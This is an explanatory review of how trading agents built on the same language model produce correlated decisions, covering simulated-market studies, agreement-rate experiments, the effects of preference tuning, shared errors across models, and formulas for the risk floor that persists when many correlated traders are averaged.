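# Herding and correlated strategies among trading agents built on the same language model

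## Simulated markets, language-model traders and the meanings of herding

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. It becomes a trading agent when it is connected to a trading account. Software sends it prices, news and a list of its holdings, and it returns an order to buy or sell. Economists and computer scientists have built artificial markets of these agents, often with between six and two dozen of them, to study how prices move when the agents trade with one another.

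In many of these markets, every trader runs on the same underlying model. These same-model agents, or copies, may have different instructions, memories or holdings, but one program makes all their decisions, so they could all buy or all sell at the same moment without having agreed to. This is a case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on very similar ones. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that monoculture can leave society worse off even when the shared algorithm is better than the alternatives. In a market, traders' mistakes partly cancel when they differ, but a mistake that everyone makes at once directly affects the price. Copies that agree on the right price could also hold the market there, so similarity alone does not determine whether the result is good or bad.

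### One round of trading

*Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2024) prints the complete input and output of one agent, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent receives a system prompt and a user prompt. The system prompt stays the same for the whole run and sets the agent's persona, in this case with a single sentence telling it that it is a speculator who tries to profit from market inefficiencies. The user prompt changes every round. In round 4 it gave the last price ($29), other traders' standing offers (at best $28 to buy and $29 to sell), the agent's own 10,000 shares and $988,500 in cash, and the recent prices. It also gave the dividend, either $0.40 or $2.40 per share with equal chance, and the 5% interest that cash earns each round.

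The model then wrote out its reasoning and its order in a fixed format. It divided the average dividend of $1.40 by 0.05 to get a value of $28, compared that with the market price of $29, and offered 1,000 shares at $29.50 or more. The offer was not filled immediately because other traders were already offering shares at $29. Software extracts each order, shuffles the traders' orders, matches buyers with sellers, and moves cash and shares between accounts. The new price and holdings go into the next user prompt, and the next round begins.

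The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, do not change as the agents trade. An agent's memory is text that the software feeds back to it. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), each agent saw its last two answers. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) gave each agent two files, one for plans and one for insights, which it could rewrite every round and read in later rounds. The details vary, but the loop is standard. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies and organized the field around the same cycle of perceiving the market, remembering, reasoning, placing orders and learning from the outcome.

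Copies of a model share the same weights, and so everything they learned in training, and they often share the same prompt. Henning and colleagues filled each of their single-model markets with twenty instances that had the same instructions and started with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. Other experimenters give the agents different starting conditions or goals. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, drew each agent's cash and shares at random and assigned it one of four mandates, such as capital preservation or steady income.

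Chance is the remaining source of difference. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same prompt can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls the randomness of the draw. Saxena and colleagues set it to 1, a fairly high value, and copies of the same model gave differing forecasts for every model tested except Gemini-3-Flash. These differences rarely changed the outcome of a market of copies from one run to the next.

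Some similarity in trading comes from the experimental set-up and would appear with any traders. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, point out that agents who all start with equal cash and equal shares reach their cash or share limits at about the same time, whichever model they use. An experimenter has to rule out this effect before attributing the similarity to the model.

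### How orders become prices

A price is wrong when it differs from the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given its expected payments. In Lopez-Lira's market that value is the $28 the speculator worked out, since $28 in cash at 5% earns the same $1.40 that a share pays on average. Henning and colleagues used an average dividend of 0.70 and the same interest rate, which gives a value of 14. They also paid out 14 per share at the end to keep the value constant for all thirty rounds, so a price of 20 in any round would be too high.

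Experimenters then need a rule that turns decisions into prices, and three rules cover most of the work.

The most familiar mechanism is an auction that matches orders. In Lopez-Lira's version, orders wait in a book until someone accepts them. Henning and colleagues collected all the orders in a round and chose the single price at which the most shares would trade. Suppose traders bid for 3 shares at 15 and 2 shares at 14, while others offer 2 shares at 13 and 3 shares at 14. At a price of 14, buyers want 5 shares and sellers offer 5, so all 5 trade. Only 3 would trade at 15 and only 2 at 13, so the price is set at 14. Trading can stop if everyone wants to buy or everyone wants to sell, so many markets include a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy slightly below the current price and sell slightly above it, and who earns the difference. Lopez-Lira's market makers are also language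 models, given a system prompt suited to the role.

In a forecasting market nobody places orders at all. Saxena and colleagues took over a laboratory experiment first run with human participants, in which six traders each predict the next period's price and the software computes the current one:

price now = (average forecast for next period + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5% interest. If all six traders forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05, or 60, which is also the fundamental value. Under this rule, a higher forecast moves the price much further when all the traders share it. If one trader forecasts 120 and the others stay at 60, the price rises to about 69.5. If all six forecast 120, it rises to about 117, so the forecast is nearly self-fulfilling.

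Ross and colleagues used a rule under which the price moves with net orders, meaning purchases minus sales:

new price = old price + δ × (net orders / number of traders)

The factor δ is the price impact, or how far a given surplus of buying or selling moves the price. It is small in a deep market and large in a thin one. A market maker with fixed quotes fills the orders, so a hundred traders can all buy without any of them selling. Because Ross and colleagues divide the surplus by the number of traders, a thousand traders making identical purchases move the price no further than a hundred would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) does not divide by the number of traders, so each additional seller pushes the price down further. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004 in calm conditions and by up to five times as much when the price is swinging. Net sales of 10,000 shares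 therefore lower the price by $4 in calm conditions and by as much as $20 in volatile ones. Whether a study finds that adding agents is dangerous depends partly on whether it divides by the number of traders.

Ross and colleagues also mixed in noise traders, who buy and sell at random and serve as a baseline. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, notes that noise traders appear in Albert Kyle's 1985 model, where an informed trader hides among them. Aldridge also cites a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which traders who bid at random, barred only from making loss-making trades, captured almost as much of the possible gains from trade as people do. However, those traders' errors were independent of one another, which cannot be assumed for copies of the same language model.

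### A hundred copies buy

Suppose a hundred copies of the same language model read that a company has earned more than expected, and all of them place buy orders. This could have happened in at least three ways.

Correlated trading among copies of a model may be a common response, in which the copies receive the same text and process it in the same way, without needing any information about one another. It may be herding, which strictly means following the actions of others against one's own information. Or it may be collusion, in which traders, with or without communicating, sustain an outcome that profits them jointly and that independent competition would undo.

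The distinction between common response and herding comes from research on human investors. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call common response "spurious herding" and illustrate true herding with a hundred investors. Twenty of them privately think an investment is worthwhile and eighty do not. If they pooled their views, they would all stay out. But they decide one after another, and if the first few are optimists, some of the pessimists infer that those investors know something and invest too. Most of the hundred can end up investing, even though eighty of them privately thought the investment was bad.

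Copies with identical prompts are unlikely to herd in the strict sense because they have no private information to override, unless one counts chance differences in their reasoning. Strict herding becomes possible if each copy receives its own analyst's note.

| Explanation | If the copies cannot see one another's orders or the resulting prices | If nobody receives the earnings report |
|---|---|---|
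| Common response | All hundred still buy | The wave of buying disappears |
| Herding | Each copy acts on its own information, and agreement falls to whatever that information supports | A few early purchases made for any other reason can still start a wave |
| Collusion | Traders cannot detect or punish one who breaks ranks, though habits they have already learned may persist | Little to learn, since the report may or may not be their cue |

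Collusion is an unlikely explanation for a hundred traders all rushing to buy, because they would drive the price up against themselves. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders who knew an asset's value and used simple learning algorithms, not language models, to learn by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. The colluding traders bought and sold too cautiously, which kept their information valuable for longer. A hundred colluding traders would therefore more likely buy a little each than all they could afford.

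Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms reached that outcome in two ways, both without agreement or communication. In some markets they learned to punish deviations by all returning to aggressive trading when the price strayed too far, which lowered everyone's profits. Hiding prices would prevent this. In noisier markets the algorithms dropped aggressive strategies after a run of bad luck and never retested them adequately, so the same learning flaw made them all trade too cautiously. This second mechanism is close to common response because it doesn't require traders to observe one another. An experimenter can test for punishment directly by forcing one trader to deviate and checking whether the others react.

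Traders are also hard to isolate from one another, because they can influence each other through prices. Li and Bandyopadhyay's prompts left out the other agents' identities, models and reasoning, but the agents acted in sequence, and each saw a recent price and quotes that earlier orders could have changed. As Li and Bandyopadhyay note, the lack of direct communication does not make the agents statistically independent. The forecasting markets have a similar problem. In *Machine Spirits*, and in the earlier experiment *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), participants see past prices and their own forecasts but never anyone else's, yet those prices depend on everyone's forecasts. One can be sure that matching forecasts are a common response, rather than a result of this indirect influence, only in the opening period, before there is any price history.

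Sometimes the circumstances narrow things down anyway. When Li and Bandyopadhyay announced that a company would issue new shares, markets made up only of Mistral agents submitted nothing but purchases, and markets made up only of Qwen agents nothing but sales. Large standing orders on both sides had kept the price between 99.50 and 100 throughout, so there was little movement for anyone to follow. Common response looks like the best explanation, and the news alone cannot have dictated the direction. (The two sets of markets did have different trading histories before the announcement, which muddies the comparison a little.)

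### Why order records are not enough

A record of the orders would show a hundred purchases at about the same time, which fits all three explanations. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubted that anyone could reliably separate intentional from spurious herding in trading data, because the data don't include traders' motives. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, writing on Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, criticized earlier studies for finding clusters of similar trades and simply calling them herding. They modeled when an informed trader would rationally go against her own information, and fitted that model to 1995 trades in one stock, Ashland Inc. They estimated that on average 2% of traders were herd buyers and 4% were herd sellers. The estimate depends on how good the model is, but it suggests that much of a visible cluster may be something other than herding.

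A language-model trader can attach a written reason to every order, but a plausible reason does not prove what caused the trade. Xia and colleagues treat faithful explanations as a goal designers still have to work toward. If an agent says it bought a stock because of strong earnings, withholding the earnings report and running the market again gives better evidence of the cause than asking the agent.

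That kind of rerun is the main reason to use simulations. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* used fifty pairs of runs for each comparison. Both markets in a pair faced the same random noise and the same shock, so any gap between them came from the traders. Experimenters also know the fundamental value at every step and can choose who trades. Ross and colleagues, for instance, replaced noise traders with language models a fifth at a time. Exact repetition is harder to guarantee. Saxena and colleagues could fix the random draws of the open models they ran themselves, but OpenAI promised only mostly repeatable answers and Google's interface offered no such control. The practical solution is to run each market many times.

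Controlling the experiments this closely leaves out much of a real market. Ross and colleagues list what theirs lacks: other assets that move together with the one on sale, market makers who pull back when trading becomes turbulent, and institutional limits on what traders may do. Lopez-Lira charged nothing for trading. Of the 80 working trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined, 47 reported explicit trading costs. Li and Bandyopadhyay's steady price helps rule out imitation, but it also means that their early experiments cannot show how similar orders affect prices. The models also date quickly. Henning and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among others, all of which their makers have since replaced several times. The experimenter also fixes who is in the market, whereas a real fund that noticed a hundred others trading exactly as it did could switch models, bet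 against them or leave.

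## How often copies of one model make the same choice

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often copies of a model make the same choice when they cannot see each other. Their task was much simpler than trading. They asked people and language models to name something from an open category, such as a city, a color, a flower, a disease or a positive number. The twelve categories came without lists of options, because language models tend to favor whatever comes first in a list.

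Each question came in three versions. In the picking version, any valid answer was acceptable. In the coordination version, a subject earned a reward only by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and in the divergence version, only by giving a different one. People were paired with other people, and models with other models. The 301 people, all in the United States, each saw one version, received $1 and could win another dollar. The models received no money, but their prompt included a sentence about a reward. The researchers asked 16 models every version of every question 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and collected 28,800 answers in November 2025.

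The outcome they report is the agreement rate, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. Suppose a model answers the city question 50 times, with 40 answers of Paris and 10 of Tokyo. The chance of drawing Paris twice is 40/50 × 39/49, and the chance of drawing Tokyo twice is 10/50 × 9/49. Together they give an agreement rate of 67%. In general, if answer r comes up m times out of N:

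agreement rate = sum over all answers r of (m / N) × (m − 1) / (N − 1)

For two different models, one multiplies each answer's share in the first model by its share in the second and adds up the products.

| Version | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Coordination (matching pays) | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Divergence (differing pays) | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

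Copies of one model made the same choice far more often than people did in all three versions, which helped them when matching was rewarded and hurt them when differing was rewarded. Two different models also agreed more often than two people did, but by a smaller margin.

Agreement rates varied widely between models. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had rates of 92%, 92% and 93%, so the incentives made practically no difference to it. Leaving it out lowers the average for copies in the divergence version from 27% to about 23%. DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 11%. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were better at making different choices than those that don't, so newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

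Ballestero and colleagues use these results to separate two kinds of similarity. Primary monoculture is the similarity that exists when nothing rewards it, measured by the 58% in the picking version. Strategic monoculture is how that similarity changes with incentives. Here it rose by 14 points when matching was rewarded and fell by 31 when differing was rewarded. To match, the models did more than repeat a favorite answer, since the number 1 made up only 6% of their answers when they could pick any positive number but 79% when they had to match. Still, pairs of models that agreed often in the picking version also tended to agree often when matching or differing was rewarded.

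The answers about cities show how an attempt to differ can fail. When any city would do, 84% of the models' answers were Tokyo or Paris. When they had to differ, the models mostly avoided both, and their most common answers were Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar, with about 17% each. The most common answer among people was Oslo, with 3%. Asked for a letter, the models answered Q a third of the time. Their written reasoning when they had to differ was mostly about finding something obscure, but other copies followed the same plan and judged the same answers obscure.

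### Why identical players need randomness

Two copies of a deterministic model always give the same output when they receive the same prompt. If they are asked to name a city and one answers Ulaanbaatar, so does the other. They therefore always succeed at a task that requires matching answers, but always fail when their answers must differ. Better reasoning doesn't help them differ, because any argument that leads one copy to another city leads the other there too.

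A player who wants to avoid a partner's choice can pick at random, giving each of n options probability 1/n. The player then matches the partner with probability 1/n and avoids a match with probability (n − 1)/n, whatever the partner does. The chance of avoiding a match is 92% for the months of the year and 99% for a hundred cities. No strategy can guarantee a better chance, because a partner who also randomizes evenly will match any choice with probability 1/n.

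Most models fall between these extremes. If a model gives each answer i with probability pᵢ, two copies agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ². This is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 1/n if all n answers are equally likely. An agreement rate of 27% is therefore equivalent to choosing evenly among fewer than four options, and the 3.5% rate among people is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 29.

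The models could usually list close to a hundred valid answers when asked, so they did not agree for lack of options. Telling them to pick at random from such a list reduced agreement considerably. With higher temperatures or assigned personas, copies were still much worse than people at giving different answers.

Players can also avoid matching without randomness if they differ in some other way. If one always answers Lima and the other always answers Oslo, they never match. That's why pairs of different models agreed only 9% of the time, compared with 27% for copies of the same model. Copies could in principle get the same benefit from different prompts, for example if each received its own number and a rule for using it. But when Ballestero and colleagues only told the models that their partner was an identical copy, agreement in the divergence version fell by an average of 2 points, which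 is not statistically significant, although models without written reasoning improved substantially.

### When traders need to differ

A trader who finds an underpriced share makes money only if others have not already bought it and driven the price up. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) links language-model agents to the El Farol Bar problem, an older puzzle with the same structure. Each person decides independently whether to go to a bar with limited room. If everyone predicts a quiet night, everyone goes and the prediction is wrong. Economists and physicists later reduced this to the minority game, in which the smaller group wins. Simple players who learn from experience can keep attendance close to capacity, provided their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated. Identical deterministic copies would all go or all stay home. In the paper's experiments, language-model agents coordinated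 no better than people or simple baselines.

Trading differs from naming cities because some shares return more than others, while every city earns the same reward. A fund that picked at random with equal odds among 500 shares would avoid a given rival's choice 499 times out of 500, but it would have to ignore its own analysis. If the choice is just between buying and selling, even perfect randomizing avoids a single rival's choice only half the time.

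Making the same choice as others is sometimes profitable in markets too. Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest won by whoever picks the faces that the other entrants pick. Copies of one model would be very good at that contest. But an investor who wants to profit from other people's buying has to buy before they do, and copies that read the same news tend to buy at the same time.

### Where the similarity comes from

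Copies of a model are similar because they share weights, but that doesn't explain why their answers fall in such a narrow range, or why separately trained models give similar answers. The two causes usually suspected are overlapping training data and tuning toward preferred answers.

Much of a model's initial training text comes from the public internet, so models from rival companies learn from many of the same pages. The next stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning follows, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). If preference tuning concentrates probability on one kind of answer, samples from the model will match more often, even though the software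 draws each one independently.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested the preference-tuning explanation in a simulated prediction market. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in the possible answers to a question, and the price of each answer serves as an estimate of the probability that it is right. The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and each began with $100. They traded on fifty questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each question had one right and one wrong answer.

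The copies took turns in random order, for three rounds per question. Each copy saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. A fixed rule then set the share of its money it bet, which was its confidence minus the answer's price. A copy that was 90% confident in an answer priced at $0.60 bet 30% of its money, and a copy whose confidence was no higher than the price bet nothing. An automated market maker sold the shares and raised the price with every purchase. If both answers were priced at $0.50, buying 100 shares of one raised its price to about $0.73.

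Begin and colleagues marked each trader right or wrong on every question and correlated these records between pairs of traders. The average correlation was 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market's answer was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a copy working alone, a difference well within the margin of error. The market's accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether it had five copies or forty.

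The 0.70 is the correlation among honest traders in markets that also contained copies instructed to bet against the truth. In two sets of runs with only honest traders, the correlations were somewhat lower, at 0.60 and 0.66. The traders saw prices, so some of the correlation could come from following the market, but that can't be the main cause because copies of Llama that worked separately still had a correlation of 0.59. Across four models, the correlation averaged 0.68 between separate copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

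To isolate the effect of preference tuning, the researchers compared versions of a model saved before and after DPO. In Tulu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In a pair of models from Princeton, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64. The Tulu results are better evidence because those models were already 64% and 68% accurate before DPO, while the Princeton model was only 54% accurate. A model that is close to guessing between two answers makes scattered mistakes, so almost any training that made its answers more consistent would raise the correlation.

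Begin and colleagues acknowledge that questions about common misconceptions may inflate the correlation, since models could have learned the same misconceptions from their training text. A Llama model with no tuning had a correlation of 0.36. Overlapping training data may well explain that starting level, but the experiment did not vary the data. The bets also only loosely resembled trades, because the traders were answering general-knowledge questions rather than valuing a company.

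A model's answers can become less varied at stages of training other than preference tuning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model Olmo 3 through three different courses of training and measured how much sixteen answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
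|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Think version learned from example answers written by just two other models and lost most of its diversity while imitating them, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version's examples came from more sources, and DPO removed considerably more of its diversity. So the choice of training examples can have the effect that Begin and colleagues attribute to preference tuning. This suggests that rival models could also become alike if their developers train them on answers from the same few models.

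*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found a much smaller effect in Mistral 7B, which was sampled ten times on each of 200 questions. The average number of distinct answers per question fell from 9.3 before tuning to 8.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.0 after DPO. The paper names DPO as the main driver because the share of questions on which all ten answers coincided rose from 1.5% to 4% at that stage, but the number of distinct answers fell about equally at both stages. Tuning clearly narrows the range of a model's answers, but the size of the effect and the stage at which it occurs depend on the tuning recipe. Neither this experiment nor the one with Olmo involved trading, and variety in written answers is only a rough guide to variety in decisions.

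### Errors that different models share

A market whose traders run on different models would still have a problem if those models made the same mistakes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from tests with known answers, not from trading.

The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The more capable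 models were also more alike in Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, though the study does not establish whether data or tuning is responsible.

Models may choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and well-written distractors could account for much of that. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate how attractive each option was. They then measured how much each pair of models agreed beyond what the whole group of 38 shared. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, this excess agreement averaged about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing was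 least alike. The writing samples came from separate, open-ended prompts, so similar writing gave some indication that two models would share failures on other tasks.

Estimating a number is closer to what a trader does when valuing a share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 2.5 million answers. Across questions, the errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. On any single question, however, copies varied independently around the model's usual answer. Their errors therefore matched because that answer was off, not because the copies influenced one another, which makes this a nearly pure case of common response. All the models overestimated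 small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the shared error, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not determine what caused the rest.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about real events. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. The contrast may be overstated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception, because each outcome would give them both the same error. Some of the 0.77 must come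 from events that were hard to predict, and the human figures don't show how much because they are based on other questions.

It is also unclear how much choosing models from different companies helps. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy and some other features, agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, by 2 points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same company.

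Different models can disagree much more in actual trading decisions. Li and Bandyopadhyay ran 30 markets in which five agents each from Mistral, Qwen and Llama read that a company was laying off a fifth of its workforce. In the round with a plainly worded announcement, Mistral agents placed 21 buy orders and no sell orders, while Qwen agents placed 5 buy orders and 67 sell orders. These are small models, and a layoff has no correct answer that they could all get wrong, so models that make the same errors on tests won't necessarily make the same trades.

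The same experiment shows a weakness in using the agreement rate for traders. Given 150 chances to trade on the plain announcement, the Mistral agents held 129 times, bought 21 times and never sold. Counting holding as a choice, their agreement rate was 76%, nearly all of it from pairs in which both agents held. A second version of the announcement explained the consequences of the layoffs and described how some traders were reacting. The Mistral agents then bought 112 times, held 38 times and again never sold. Their agreement rate fell to 62%, although they placed more than five times as many buy orders.

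## Why correlated decisions do not average out

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues against monoculture with a model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, or it can buy a ranking from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate. Recruiters at different firms make independent mistakes, but firms that buy from the vendor receive the same list. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

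Suppose the pool has one excellent candidate and two equally poor ones. A recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. If both firms use the algorithm's ranking, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of the firms hires her 85% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the first firm to choose hires the excellent candidate 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it hires a poor candidate. The second firm then hires her if its own recruiter ranked her first (60%), or ranked her second behind the candidate the first firm hired (half of 20%). The total is 60% + 40% × 70%, or 88%. The less accurate method leads to her being hired more often because the second firm's recruiter ranks the candidates independently.

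Each firm still has a reason to buy the algorithm's ranking. Its own chance of getting the excellent candidate, averaged over going first and going second, is:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it, and each ends up with 42.5% when it could have had 44%.

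Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is some more accurate algorithm that two firms will both adopt in place of their recruiters, however good the recruiters are, leaving the firms jointly worse off. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately.

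The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiter. The firm would do better with its recruiter if its rival also used one, because the rival would then be a weaker competitor. Both firms are therefore worse off when both use the algorithm than when both use recruiters. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate, both firms adopt it, and most of that loss remains.

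The losses in the worked cases are small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average payoff was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss was about 4%. Under Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking causes no loss, because the second name on the shared list is on average as good as the top remaining name on an independent list. Under another model, with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by using its rival's list than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

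Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms that choose their rankings selfishly still get at least half of the best achievable total value, provided that no candidate has negative value and every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. This limits the harm from ordinary noise, but the guarantee weakens as rankings become systematically wrong, and it disappears if they can be wrong without limit. Shared misconceptions among language models are closer to systematic error than to ordinary noise.

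Unlike in this model, a second buyer in a market isn't turned away but pays a higher price. Even so, a second copy of the same language model doesn't add an independent judgment, and a short calculation shows how much that matters when there are many copies.

### What remains after averaging

Let each of N traders place an order, counted as positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Each order has variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders' orders is ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average order:

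variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as the number of traders, N, grows. The second term, the risk floor, doesn't contain N, so that part of the variance remains however many traders there are.

Independent traders have ρ = 0, so their average has a variance of σ²/N. Asking how many independent traders would produce the same variance as the correlated group gives the effective number of traders:

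effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians know this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Correlation ρ | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1,000 traders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
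| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.01 between traders' decisions would be hard to notice in a group of ten, but with that correlation, the decisions of a million traders average out only as well as those of a hundred independent traders.

The row for 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues, who gave several language models the same trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's order that the share's mispricing explained. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. Their ratio is about 0.48, so even an enormous crowd of such traders averages out only about as well as two independent traders. The standard deviation of the crowd's average order would be about 69% of a single trader's, compared with 10% for a hundred independent traders.

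Ross and colleagues also drew random groups of two to eight models and found that the variance of the group average closely followed the formula. This is a limited test because the formula is an algebraic identity. They say that it still needs to be tested whether ρ stays the same in a real market of thousands of traders.

If prices respond to total orders rather than the average, as in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, correlation matters even more. The total order of a hundred traders has a standard deviation of 10σ if they trade independently, and about 70σ if their orders have a correlation of 0.48.

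The formula covers only variance, so it misses any constant error. If every copy always values shares 10% too high, the average is also 10% too high and its variance is zero. Fortuna and Bertalanič found such a bias in models' answers to their estimation questions. All fifteen models overestimated on average, ten of them by a statistically significant margin, so combining models did not reduce the bias.

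Regulators usually care more about rare large losses than about variance. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System, proved a similar result for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. When agents share a foundation model, their common exposure sets a minimum expected shortfall, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative, so the proof doesn't establish how large that minimum is.

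### Correcting the price, and everything else

Similar orders do no harm if they all push the price towards fundamental value. Ross and colleagues therefore split each order into two parts:

order = λ × (value − price) + residual

The first part is called corrective. λ is the slope of a straight line fitted to the trader's orders, and it measures how strongly the trader responds to mispricing. Suppose a share is worth $120 but trades at $100, and a trader with λ = 1.2 buys 30 shares. The corrective part is 24 shares (1.2 times the $20 gap). The other 6 are the residual, which might come from a recent upward trend, an analyst's opinion or a lack of other uses for the cash.

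When traders share the corrective part of their orders, the price reaches fundamental value sooner, but a shared residual pushes it away again. If corrective orders close half of the gap between price and fundamental value each round, and the average residual adds a fresh disturbance with variance V, the variance of the gap settles at V / (1 − 0.5²), or about 1.33V. Adding traders lowers V only as far as the risk floor, so some mispricing persists in a market of any size. The mispricing is larger if residuals persist from one round to the next, as they would if traders stayed pessimistic for a week.

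Ross and colleagues divide the residual further, into three parts that they assume to be uncorrelated:

- a family-shared part, which all traders running on the same family of models have in common;
- a population-shared part, which all traders have in common whichever model they use;
- an individual part, which belongs to one trader alone.

The variance of the residual, σ², is the sum of the variances of its three parts. Two copies of a model share the family and population parts, so their correlation is [σ²(family) + σ²(population)] / σ². Traders from different families share only the population part, so their correlation is σ²(population) / σ².

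Now divide the traders equally among M families. Each family's shared part has a weight of 1/M in the average. If these parts are independent of one another, their combined variance is M × σ²(family) / M², or σ²(family)/M. The individual parts average out as the number of traders grows, but the population-shared part is the same for everyone, so averaging leaves it untouched:

risk floor with M families = σ²(family) / M + σ²(population)

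In Begin and colleagues' prediction market, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. If the total variance is 1, the family-shared part is 0.28, the population-shared part 0.40 and the individual part 0.32. One family then counts as at most 1.5 independent traders, two families as 1.9, four as 2.1, and an unlimited number as 2.5. Mixing families therefore helps only a little, and most of the gain comes from the first few.

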